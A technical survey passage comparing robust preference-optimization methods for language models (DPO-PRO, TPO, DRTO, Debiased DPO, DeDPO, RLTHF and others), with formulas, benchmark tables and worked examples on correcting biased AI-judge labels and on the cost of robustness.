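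DPO-PRO was also applied to a maternal health programme in India run by the non-profit ARMMAN. Health workers can make only a few calls each week, and Llama 3 8B had to turn instructions such as "prioritise young mothers" into a formula for choosing whom to call. GPT-4o-mini labelled 9,500 pairs of formulas, answering ten times for each pair, and later judged the results. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. Adding errors nearly doubled DPO-PRO's win rate, which is odd and may mean the measurements are unstable. A bias in GPT-4o-mini would have affected both the synthetic training labels and the evaluation, so the test couldn't have detected it.

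Kim, Verma and colleagues (2026) also report in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* that DPO-PRO performed about as well on this task as an earlier self-reflection method, while using much less compute per use.

Another label-only method, from *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that each answer has a single score. The goal is a model whose answers win as often as possible against the hardest competing model, under the worst preference probabilities in a KL set. One radius covers all the pairs of answers for a prompt, so the worst case can concentrate on a few pairs. Four answers make six pairs, and correcting the example judge's bias on all six would require a radius of about 1.1. In a summarisation test, outside LLM judges preferred the robust model to a non-robust version in five of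 six configurations. Those judges could share a bias, so this is only indirect evidence about people's preferences.

### Groups of users: two methods called GRPO

Average-loss training favours the largest group of users. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues proposed a remedy called Group DRO, which trains against the worst mixture of known groups. Ramesh and colleagues adapted it to preference data in 2024 as Group Robust Preference Optimization:

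```
min over θ  [ max over ω  Σ ω_g · (average DPO loss in group g) ]
```

The group weights ω_g are non-negative and sum to one. If the set allows any such weights, the inner maximum is the model's current loss on its worst group. Developers have to know which group each example belongs to.

This differs from Group Relative Policy Optimization, also abbreviated GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced the same year and which became popular for training reasoning models. In that method, a group is several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. That method doesn't guard against differences between users.

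In the earlier example, where a 10% minority wants the short pizza answer, a model trained with a group-robust method learns a 50% preference for that answer, the point at which the two groups' losses are equal. If the prompt shows which group a user belongs to, the model can give each group the answer it prefers.

The method can't remove a bias that affects every group, because changing the mixture of groups doesn't change the labels within them. It could be useful if developers grouped examples by the source of their labels. A set that allows any mixture would then include one made up only of human-labelled examples, provided the developers had collected some. The set covers a difference in response style only if some mixture of the existing groups has the desired style.

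### TPO: groups, prompts and labels together

Jian and Yang combine several of these ideas in TPO, giving each kind of shift its own radius. The mix of groups can move within a total-variation ball around the training mix. The prompts can move within a Wasserstein ball; in practice, training searches for small changes to each prompt's vector that raise the loss. The labels can flip with probability at most ρ, and the responses stay fixed.

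With M for the score gap in favour of the recorded winner, the label part changes the DPO loss to

```
−log σ(M) + ρ · max(M, 0)
```

As in DPO-PRO, the penalty grows with the model's confidence, but its strength is the same for every pair in a group because TPO treats each label as a plain yes or no. The loss is lowest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), so at ρ = 0.05 the best confidence in each label is 95% instead of 100%. To turn the example judge's 40% into 70%, the worst case would have to flip half of the labels that favour the long answer, which requires ρ = 0.5. At that radius, the best score gap is zero and the model has no preference.

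Jian and Yang tested TPO on a dataset of emotional text, with two reward functions supplying the labels. They created groups by clustering the examples, changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the balance between the reward functions. The combined test applied all three shifts at once. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, preference accuracy was:

| Method | No shift: average, worst group | Combined shift: average, worst group |
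|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9%, 77.8% | 82.6%, 76.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8%, 81.4% | 81.3%, 75.2% |
| WDPO | 84.9%, 84.1% | 84.2%, 78.8% |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9%, 77.3% | 82.1%, 76.1% |
| TPO, all three | 87.0%, 85.1% | 85.3%, 79.9% |

TPO also had the best average accuracy in every setting on Llama 3.2 1B. WDPO's advantage over DPO didn't carry over to that model. Under the combined shift, WDPO averaged 86.7% and DPO averaged 87.4%. This is the only test of WDPO here by a separate team, and its results are less favourable to WDPO than those of the original experiments.

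The groups-only version is a form of Group Robust Preference Optimization. Even when only the mix of groups changed, it raised worst-group accuracy on Qwen only from 76.2% with DPO to 76.8%, and left it almost unchanged on Llama. The method might do better with real groups of users, since preferences may not differ between clusters of similar text.

In a separate test, Jian and Yang trained Llama 3.2 1B on corrupted preference labels and kept the test labels clean. Robust DPO did best when they flipped labels at random, while TPO did best at high corruption rates when they flipped the pairs with the largest reward differences. Errors of the second kind follow a pattern, as a biased judge's do, but they affect the most clear-cut pairs, whereas a mild length bias would mostly change the close ones.

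At the best radius for each model, TPO raised instruction-following on the general benchmarks from 61.5% to 65.6% for the 3B Llama and from 75.4% to 79.6% for the 8B. Other results changed little. TPO's data were synthetic because all the labels came from reward models. However, neither the benchmarks nor the emotion test measured a gap between machine and human labels. TPO's set also excludes changes in response style because it holds the responses fixed.

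### DRTO: spans within a response

A long solution can be mostly sound but go wrong at one step, so *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies worst-case weights to parts of a response. Its method, DRTO, builds on RTO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives each token its own reward. DRTO splits each response into at most eight spans, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%, where the response could probably have continued in different ways. It then calculates each span's average loss and finds the worst-case reweighting of the spans in the batch.

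One version uses a KL ball. The other uses the chi-squared divergence and trains on a simple upper bound:

```
mean span loss + √ρ · (standard deviation of the span losses)
```

At the start of each update, a token's loss is the negative of its advantage, an estimate of how much better that token was than the model's average choice. DRTO therefore puts extra weight on spans that were worse than expected.

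Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and Qwen3 8B on 5,000 coding prompts:

| Benchmark | RTO | DRTO, KL | DRTO, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.2% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| The same problems in Spanish | 66.0% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 18.0% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
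| Python functions (HumanEval) | 87.8% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 60.6% | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.8% | 40.5% | 40.0% |

The mathematics gains were largest on GSM8K, the benchmark closest to the training data, and small on the Spanish version of the same problems. This looks more like a general improvement than protection against shift. The coding gains partly reflect a weak baseline, because ordinary fine-tuning scored 69.4% on MBPP and 40.5% on LiveCodeBench. Dividing responses into spans seems to have helped the chi-squared version, which scored only 18.6% on MATH-500 when it weighted whole responses. But each result comes from one training run, and with 500 problems a four-point difference is less than two standard errors. Training took 16% to 17% longer than with RTO.

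DRTO changes the weight on each span but treats the rewards as correct, so its uncertainty set can't include a systematic bias in the labels behind them. The set also can't include another source's style, because the model being trained writes all the responses. Models supplied the rewards in these tests, but the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the tests provide no evidence about human preferences.

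### The methods compared

| Method | What the worst case may change | Uncertainty set | Extra data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Weights of whole examples | KL ball | None | Beat DPO when machine-scored objectives changed; DPO baseline weak on benchmarks |
| WDPO | Whole examples, including nearby unseen text | Wasserstein ball, approximated by a gradient penalty | None | As for KLDPO; beat DPO on one of two models in Jian and Yang's test |
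| Total-variation methods | Whole examples, or prompts alone in reinforcement learning | Total-variation ball | None | Small average gains, also without a shift |
| DPO-PRO | Labels | Chi-squared ball for each pair | Preference probabilities | Helped with 60% of labels flipped; mixed results at 30% |
| Robust Nash Alignment | Labels | KL ball shared by all pairs for a prompt | Preference probabilities for all pairs | LLM judges favoured it in five of six summarisation tests |
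| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Mix of user groups | Set of group weights | Group labels | Little effect on worst-group accuracy with clustered groups |
| TPO | Groups, prompts and labels | A separate Wasserstein ball for each | Group labels or clusters | Best average accuracy on two small models |
| DRTO | Weights of spans within responses | KL or chi-squared ball | None beyond RTO's | Better than RTO on most reasoning tests, from single runs |

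## Can a small set of human labels correct AI labels directly?

A small random sample of human labels can show which way an AI judge's labels are wrong and by how much, and training can then subtract the error. This can restore the right order of two answers even when the judge consistently gets it wrong, which worst-case training can't do. But a small sample gives a noisy estimate of the error, and correcting with a noisy estimate can be worse than ignoring the AI labels.

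### Subtracting the measured error

Debiased DPO, which Xia and colleagues proposed in February 2026, uses a large set of N AI-labelled pairs and a smaller set of n human-labelled pairs. The AI judge labels the second set too, so each of those pairs has two labels. The method computes the ordinary DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs. It then computes the loss on the human-labelled pairs twice, once with each kind of label, and subtracts the difference:

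```
L(θ) =  average of ℓ(θ; AI label)                                over the N AI-labelled pairs
      − average of w · [ ℓ(θ; AI label) − ℓ(θ; human label) ]    over the n human-labelled pairs
```

Suppose the loss on the AI-labelled pairs is 0.50. On the human-labelled pairs, the loss is 0.48 with AI labels and 0.60 with human labels. With w = 1, the corrected loss is 0.50 − (0.48 − 0.60) = 0.62, so the AI labels made the model look better than it was. The correction depends on the model's parameters, so it changes the training gradient as well as the reported loss.

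The weight w is a density ratio that allows for different response sources in the two sets:

```
w = [ π_AI(y₁ | x) · π_AI(y₂ | x) ] / [ π_Hum(y₁ | x) · π_Hum(y₂ | x) ]
```

Here π_AI is the source of the responses in the AI-labelled set, and π_Hum is the source of those in the human-labelled set. If the sources are the same, w is 1. Otherwise the weights have the usual problems of density ratios, especially for long responses. The weights also don't correct for differences in prompts, so an error measured on cooking questions may not apply to coding questions.

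The method adapts prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for estimating quantities such as averages. A researcher predicts the answers for a large sample, checks predictions against real answers for a small sample, and uses the average error to correct the estimate. The original framework assumes that both samples come from the same distribution, so Xia and colleagues added the density ratio.

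### Why the correction is unbiased

If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs, the two AI-label terms cancel on average:

```
E[L] = E[ℓ(AI label)] − E[ℓ(AI label)] + E[ℓ(human label)] = E[ℓ(human label)]
```

This holds no matter how inaccurate the judge is. In the running example, the correction changes the judge's 40% preference for the short pizza answer to people's 70%, because 40% − (40% − 70%) = 70%.

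The result depends on how developers collect the labels. The same judge, with the same instructions, must label both the human-labelled pairs and the rest. The human labels must reflect the target preferences, because the method copies any bias in them. The judge also must not have learned from the human-labelled pairs. If it has memorised those labels, its measured error will be close to zero, even though it may mislabel other pairs.

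Most pairs never receive a human label, so the correction reaches them only through features they share with the labelled ones. A random sample should reveal a general bias towards length but may not reveal one that affects only a rare topic.

### When the human sample is too small

Let z be 1 if the human label favours the first response and 0 if not, let ẑ be the same for the AI label, and let m be the model's score gap in favour of the first response. For DPO, the difference between the two losses is then

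```
ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) = (z − ẑ) · m
```

Only pairs on which the human and AI labels disagree contribute to the correction. To see how noisy the correction is, suppose every score gap in the earlier example has a size of 1.2. The losses of 0.60 and 0.48 then mean that the human labels contradict the model on 28% of the pairs and the AI labels contradict it on 18%. If the human and AI labels disagree with each other on 30% of the pairs, the difference in loss has a standard deviation of about 0.65 per pair. With 100 human-labelled pairs, the 95% margin of error is 0.13, slightly larger than the correction of 0.12. With 2,500 pairs, it is 0.025.

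A developer could avoid this noise by training on the human labels alone, so adding AI labels is worthwhile only if it improves on that. At the start of training, the model has no preference, and each human label contributes a gradient of size ½ with respect to the score gap, or ¼ when squared. The correction has size 1 when the human and AI labels disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average square is the disagreement rate. With plenty of AI labels and w = 1, Debiased DPO therefore gives a less noisy gradient than human labels alone only if the disagreement rate is below about 25%.

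The judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench disagreed with people on 15% to 21% of comparisons, excluding ties. By this calculation, correcting the judges' labels would help as much as having about 1.2 to 1.7 times as many human labels. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the low price of AI labels might suggest.

A later version of prediction-powered inference, called PPI++, reduces the reliance on poor predictions. Applied here, it would multiply both AI-label terms by a number a between 0 and 1:

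```
L = average human-label loss + a · [ AI-label loss, large set − AI-label loss, human-labelled set ]
```

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed a. It uses only human labels when a = 0 and applies the full correction when a = 1. With the best choice of a and evenly split preferences, using the same judges would be like having about 1.5 to 2 times as many human labels.

Xia and colleagues also prove an error bound for Debiased DPO. The part due to the human sample scales with √(ν/n), where ν is the disagreement rate and n is the number of human labels, so a more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Errors in the density ratio also matter less when ν is small. But the bound omits constant factors, so a developer can't use it to decide when to prefer human labels alone. It also contains 1/ε, where ε is no larger than the smallest probability of any response under the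 reference model. This makes the bound, like DDRO's, too loose to be useful for responses of realistic length.

### Testing Debiased DPO

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues took a dataset of trusted labels and randomly flipped 40% of them to imitate AI labels. They then restored the trusted labels on a random 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a weak language model supplied the AI labels and a stronger one replaced the human labellers. The summaries and dialogue results below use a low sampling temperature, which makes answers less random:

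| Task | Source of the "human" labels | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all "human" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue (HH) | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | Qwen3 30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

A sentiment classifier compared the reviews with the starting model's reviews, and language models compared the other answers with the dataset's responses. Debiased DPO clearly beat DPO trained on the mixed labels. On summaries and ordinary dialogue, it nearly matched DPO trained entirely on human labels.

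The experiments don't include DPO trained only on the 20% with trusted labels. This is a serious omission, since a 40% disagreement rate is well above the break-even point. At that rate, the full correction has about 1.6 times the gradient variance of the human labels alone, and even with the best value of a, the flipped labels would help only as much as about 4% more human labels. Debiased DPO may have done better because it let the trusted labels outweigh the bad ones, and training on the trusted labels alone would also remove the bad labels' influence.

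Random flips also imitate a biased judge poorly. The weak-judge test is closer, because Qwen3 1.7B probably makes errors that follow a pattern. But it agreed with the stronger model on only 62.4% of pairs, and the stronger model also judged the final answers. All the human-labelled pairs in the main tests came from the same source as the rest, so w should have been 1 and those tests did not test the density-ratio correction.

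### A version without Bradley–Terry

Debiased DPO still assumes that each answer has a single score. Xia and colleagues drop this assumption in Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, or DIPO. It maximises the probability that people prefer the model's answer to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for drift. During training, the current model and the reference model write new answers and an AI judge compares them. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled pairs, with weights that make those pairs stand in for the new answers:

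```
weight = [ π(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x) ] / [ π_Hum(y₁ | x) · π_Hum(y₂ | x) ]
```

These weights change as the model π changes, so the method limits extreme values. Its main theoretical advantage is that the leading bias depends on the product of the error in the judge's preferences and the error in the estimated response source. This product is small if either error is small.

Xia and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, DIPO estimates this probability more precisely than human labels alone, and as precisely as any regular method can. But the proof requires the judge's error to shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so it doesn't cover a judge with a fixed bias towards length.

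DIPO's gains were mostly smaller than Debiased DPO's. On summaries, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, compared with 66.2% for the uncorrected version and 85.3% for training on all the trusted labels. Sampled IPO, an uncorrected method that trains on fixed pairs, won 73.1%. Adding a second estimate based only on the trusted labels raised DIPO to 77.6%. This fits the calculation above, since the second estimate reduces the influence of AI labels that are wrong 40% of the time.

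The DIPO experiments used no human judgments, because people would have had to label new answers throughout training. Qwen3 1.7B supplied the "human" labels for the main summary and dialogue tests, although it had supplied the biased AI labels when the team tested Debiased DPO. The results therefore show how well DIPO recovers the preferences of a chosen model.

### The same correction for image generators

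*DeDPO* applies the correction to models that generate images from text. Its experiments took 5,000 pairs of images, kept the human labels on 1,250 and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, label the rest. Unlike the language experiments, they include a version trained only on the 1,250 human labels. The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images:

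| Dataset and generator | DPO, 1,250 human labels | DPO, mixed labels | DeDPO | DPO, 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

DeDPO beat the human-only version every time, and on FiFA it roughly matched training on four times as many human labels. Scores varied by only about 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, so chance differences in the generated images don't explain the FiFA gains. On HPDv2, training on 5,000 human labels was barely better than training on 1,250, so the correction had little room to improve the results.

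The FiFA gains may not all come from information in the AI labels. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, which by the earlier calculation is equivalent to having at most about 1.6 times as many human labels. CLIP, an older image–text model, agreed with people only about half the time, no better than guessing. With CLIP's labels, DeDPO still scored 21.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. On SDXL it scored 22.57, the same as with human labels alone, as one would expect if the AI labels were useless.

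One possible explanation for the first result is that DeDPO makes larger updates. The correction is equivalent to changing the labels on the human-labelled pairs:

```
new label = AI label + [ (n_l + n_u)/n_l ] · ( human label − AI label )
```

With n_l = 1,250 human-labelled pairs and n_u = 3,750 others, the multiplier is 4. If a person prefers the first image and the AI prefers the second, the label becomes 4 instead of 1, and in the opposite case it becomes −3 instead of 0. The loss on such a pair has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the score gap grows. The proofs for both this method and Debiased DPO rule this out by assuming limits on the scores, but in practice a flexible model could overfit the few pairs where the labels disagree. Developers would need to watch for this and stop training early if it happened.

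More AI labels can't remove the noise in the human sample. With about 1,200 human labels, DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the AI-labelled set grew from 3,800 to 98,800 pairs. Ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels scored highest with 8,800 AI-labelled pairs and slightly lower with more.

*DeDPO* also compares systematic errors with random ones. With Qwen's labels, Dr. DPO scored 21.63, below ordinary DPO's 21.71 and DeDPO's 21.91. With 20% of the human labels flipped at random instead, Dr. DPO scored 21.66, above DPO's 21.49 but below DeDPO's 21.72. These results support the distinction between the two kinds of error and show the value of knowing which labels to trust. Dr. DPO reduces the weight on high-loss examples, so this isn't a test of worst-case training, although *DeDPO* presents it as one.

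When Qwen and people disagreed, Qwen tended to favour images that followed the requested style, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even if it ignored part of the prompt. A developer who wants images that follow instructions might not want to correct Qwen's preference.

### Sending selected cases to people

Debiased DPO needs people to label a random sample, so they put effort into pairs that the AI labelled correctly. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to send people only the doubtful pairs. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. They keep labels with strong agreement, automatically flip those with equally strong disagreement, and have people label pairs starting just above the flipped ones in the ranking.

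The next reward model trains on the kept pairs and the human-labelled ones, with each human-labelled pair repeated four times. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the latest reward model labels the full dataset for DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compares the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 4,000 prompts:

| Labels used for DPO | HH | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
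| GPT-4o, with random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF used only 6% to 7% as many human annotations as full labelling, but the last two rows qualify that figure. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that contradicted its predictions, which was 25% of HH and 20% of the summaries. They treated the edited labels as the human ones throughout, so the small set of "human" annotations depended on a full set of real ones. The editing also probably made the task easier for a method that relies on reward models, because it left only labels that agreed with one.

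The original human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points on HH and 0.2 on summaries. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 1.1 points, so neither gap is clearly different from zero. AI labels were about as useful as unedited human ones for these datasets and this AI judge.

Choosing the right pairs for humans to label helped only slightly by itself. In a test on HH that began with GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of targeted annotation raised reward-model accuracy from 75.0% to 75.8%. Accuracy reached 87.7% when the researchers also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels. The version with random human corrections appears to lack these two steps, so its lower win rate doesn't show how much selection alone helps.

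Selecting labels for human review this way misses errors that the judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o nearly always labels the long pizza recipe as better, the reward model learns to score it higher too, so those labels aren't selected for human review. The rare label that correctly favours the short recipe looks like an error, and RLTHF may flip it. RLTHF also has people review a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check could catch a badly misaligned judge but could easily miss a modest bias.

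*Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), uses human guidance on a much larger scale. Over eight rounds, annotators verified some pairs while language models labelled others, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Each round focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. Reward models and language models then filtered the rest without human help, keeping 26 million of 40 million pairs. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

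The quality of the human work also mattered. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 when they also had guidelines, search engines and language models to help them check facts and code. Liu and colleagues still count this as human annotation because a person makes the final decision. A method that treats human labels as the truth, as Debiased DPO does, therefore depends on how carefully people produced them.

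A small labelled set can also be used to generate more labels without correcting them. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled pairs to find a score threshold that separates winning from losing responses, then labels single responses by whether they exceed it. With 1% of UltraFeedback, this method beat others trained on 10%. But GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and the method doesn't measure or remove bias in the scores.

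### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Human data needed | Can it reverse a consistent bias? | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction (Debiased DPO, DeDPO) | A random sample that the judge also labels | Yes | Sample too small or unrepresentative; judge trained on the sample; unreliable density ratios |
| Selection (RLTHF) | Labels on doubtful pairs | Only if those pairs reveal it | Reward model learns the judge's bias and treats it as correct |
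| Worst-case training | None | No | Range of distributions misses the real preference, or leaves the model undecided |

Correction is the natural choice when a developer can collect a few thousand careful human labels and suspects that the AI labels have a systematic bias. Training on the human labels alone is a useful baseline, since the AI labels may add little. Selection suits an AI judge that is mostly right but often wrong on certain kinds of cases. Worst-case training is for shifts that a developer can't sample, such as requests from future users.

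Developers could combine correction with selection by choosing pairs for human labelling at random, with a higher chance for doubtful ones. Each human-labelled pair would then be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a pair with a 10% chance would count ten times. Every pair needs some chance of selection, including pairs the reward model scores with high confidence, or the correction would miss errors in those pairs.

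Combining correction with worst-case training is harder because KL-based DRO applies an exponential to each loss, and a corrected label of 4 can produce an extreme loss. If the model prefers the second image by a score gap of 1, a label of 4 gives a loss of 4.3, compared with 1.3 for a label of 1. At λ = 1, this makes the example's worst-case weight about 20 times as large. Averaging the corrected loss within large groups before taking the worst case would reduce this problem.

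Another option is to use the human labels to position the uncertainty set. Suppose people label 200 pairs like the pizza one and prefer the short answer in 70% of them, with a margin of error of about six points. A label-only method such as DPO-PRO could then guard against preferences from 64% to 76% instead of a range around the judge's 40%. It would learn 64%, which is cautious but still ranks the short answer higher. None of these papers tests this combination.

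## What does robustness cost in average performance?

Robust training usually raises the loss on data like the training data and lowers it on some other distributions. Write θ_avg for the parameters that average-loss training finds and θ_rob for those that robust training finds. The cost and the gain are then

```
cost = E_P[ ℓ(θ_rob) ] − E_P[ ℓ(θ_avg) ]
gain = E_Q₀[ ℓ(θ_avg) ] − E_Q₀[ ℓ(θ_rob) ]
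```

The cost can't be negative if θ_avg is the best choice for P. In practice, training doesn't find the best choice exactly, so measured costs vary. Without a shift, WDPO scored two points below DPO in Jian and Yang's test, while robust DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO in Mandal and colleagues' test. The gain from robust training can also be negative if the target distribution isn't one that robust training helps with.

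### One setting for two kinds of request

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, θ, for how much detail to put in an answer. In 80% of the training data, users want the short pizza recipe and the loss is θ². In the other 20%, they want the long one and the loss is (θ − 1)². If the second region makes up a share s of the data, the mean loss is

```
(1 − s) θ² + s (θ − 1)² = (θ − s)² + s(1 − s)
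```

The best θ is therefore s. Minimizing the average loss gives θ = 0.2 and a mean training loss of 0.16. Minimizing the loss in the worse of the two regions gives θ = 0.5, where both regions have a loss of 0.25. The mean training loss is then also 0.25, which is 0.09 higher than when minimizing the average loss.

Whether robustness is worth the lower average performance depends on s, the second region's share of the target distribution. At θ = 0.2, the loss is 0.04 in the first region and 0.64 in the second, so the mean loss under the target is 0.04 + 0.6s. At the robust choice, θ = 0.5, the mean loss is 0.25 for any s. The robust choice is better only if 0.04 + 0.6s exceeds 0.25, which requires s to be above 35%, so a rise from 20% to 30% isn't enough.

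Robustness lowers average performance only because the same θ has to be used for both regions. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of user would lose no performance in either region.

### How far to guard

A KL ball with a small radius lets the second region's share rise only a little, and robust training then picks the largest share in the ball as its θ, up to 0.5:

| Radius ρ | Largest share covered | θ | Mean training loss | Loss if the true share is 30% | Loss if it is 60% |
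|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.22 or more | 50% or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Increasing the radius from zero to 0.03 lowers performance on the training mix by 0.01 and raises it by 0.07 if the true share is 60%. The last increase, from 0.10 to 0.22, lowers performance on the training mix by another 0.05 and adds only 0.03 at the 60% share. This pattern is fairly general because a smooth average loss is flat near its minimum. Small moves away from the minimum raise the loss very little, and the increase grows with the square of the distance.

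A larger uncertainty set limits the loss under extreme shifts, but if the true share is 30%, the largest radius gives the worst result in the table.

A good estimate of the target avoids part of this drop in average performance. If a classifier correctly put the second region's share at 30%, weighting the examples to match would give θ = 0.3 and a loss of 0.21, the lowest possible for that target. In general, an estimate ŝ adds (ŝ − s)² to the lowest possible loss, so weighting beats average-loss training whenever the estimate is closer than the training share to the true share s. An estimate of 70% would give a loss of 0.37, higher than any in the 30% column.

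A developer who trusts the 30% estimate to within five points could guard against shares from 25% to 35%. That gives θ = 0.35, and the loss is still about 0.21. DoRA has a similar aim, although its KL ball stays centred on the training distribution.

Even exact weights can increase estimation error when data are limited. In regression tests in *TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026), a method that in effect limits the weights did better on the target than importance weighting with the true densities. The paper's error bound contains the same trade-off, since moving the training criterion closer to the target increases part of the estimation error.

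### Worst-case training may not change a classifier's decisions

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that robust training may not change a classifier in any way that matters. They study uncertainty sets based on f-divergences, a family of distances that includes KL, and count each wrong answer as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0.

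When every mistake has the same loss, the worst case moves weight from right answers to wrong ones. In a KL ball of radius 0.10, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case rate of about 26%, and 20% becomes about 40%. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the radius is large enough for the worst case to reach 100%.

Training needs a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, in place of this count of errors. Two further theorems cover that case:

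- If the model can represent any function and training uses the true distribution, worst-case training can end with the same decisions as average-loss training.
- With finite data and an ordinary model, any solution of worst-case training is also a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of average-loss training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers.

The first theorem is consistent with the earlier result for a single pair, where KL-based DRO weakened a preference but never reversed it. The second theorem applies to DPO, whose loss is a logistic function of a single score gap, but not to listwise losses.

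The objection matters most for preference accuracy, which counts only which answer ranks higher. The text a model writes also depends on its probabilities, and a less confident preference leaves the model closer to its reference. Real models also share capacity between prompts, so robust training can change some rankings. The result on error counts implies that such a change lowers the worst-case error over the whole ball only if it also lowers the ordinary error, but it may still help on one particular target.

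Hu and colleagues blame the sets themselves, which let the weight of every example vary separately. Their remedy, an early form of Group DRO, makes all the examples in a group share one weight. With a chi-squared distance and a small radius δ, the worst-case error becomes

```
ordinary error + √δ · (standard deviation of the groups' error rates)
```

Two classifiers with the same ordinary error can now differ in robustness. The experiments used linear models on eight datasets, with each class as a group. These four show the range of error rates. "Unshifted" data have the training mix of classes, and "shifted" data have the worst mix within the radius:

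| Dataset | Unshifted: average-loss | Unshifted: worst case over examples | Unshifted: worst case over groups | Shifted: average-loss | Shifted: worst case over examples | Shifted: worst case over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| phishing | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
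| satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

On the adult dataset, the group method lost 3.4 points in average performance and gained 11.3 under the shift. On satimage it lost seven points and gained nothing, even though the test used the same groups and radius as training. Four more comparisons used subcategories as groups. Across all twelve comparisons, training for the worst case over single examples always gave a higher ordinary error than average-loss training, and in nine it also did worse under the shift. Linear models are very different from language models, but these results are a warning against giving up average performance for robustness to arbitrary reweightings.

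### Weights can fade as a network fits its data

A large network can often fit every training example, and then it no longer has to fit some at the expense of others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Each differently weighted model was a majority vote of nine networks, and on average 82% of these models agreed about a test image. Among single networks that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed.

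The same happened with BERT on a paraphrase task, but under extreme weights the predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common regulariser, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights' effect faded.

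*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains the result and extends it to DRO, where the weights change during training. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights only change the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, these steps can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the data. Every weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at the same parameters.

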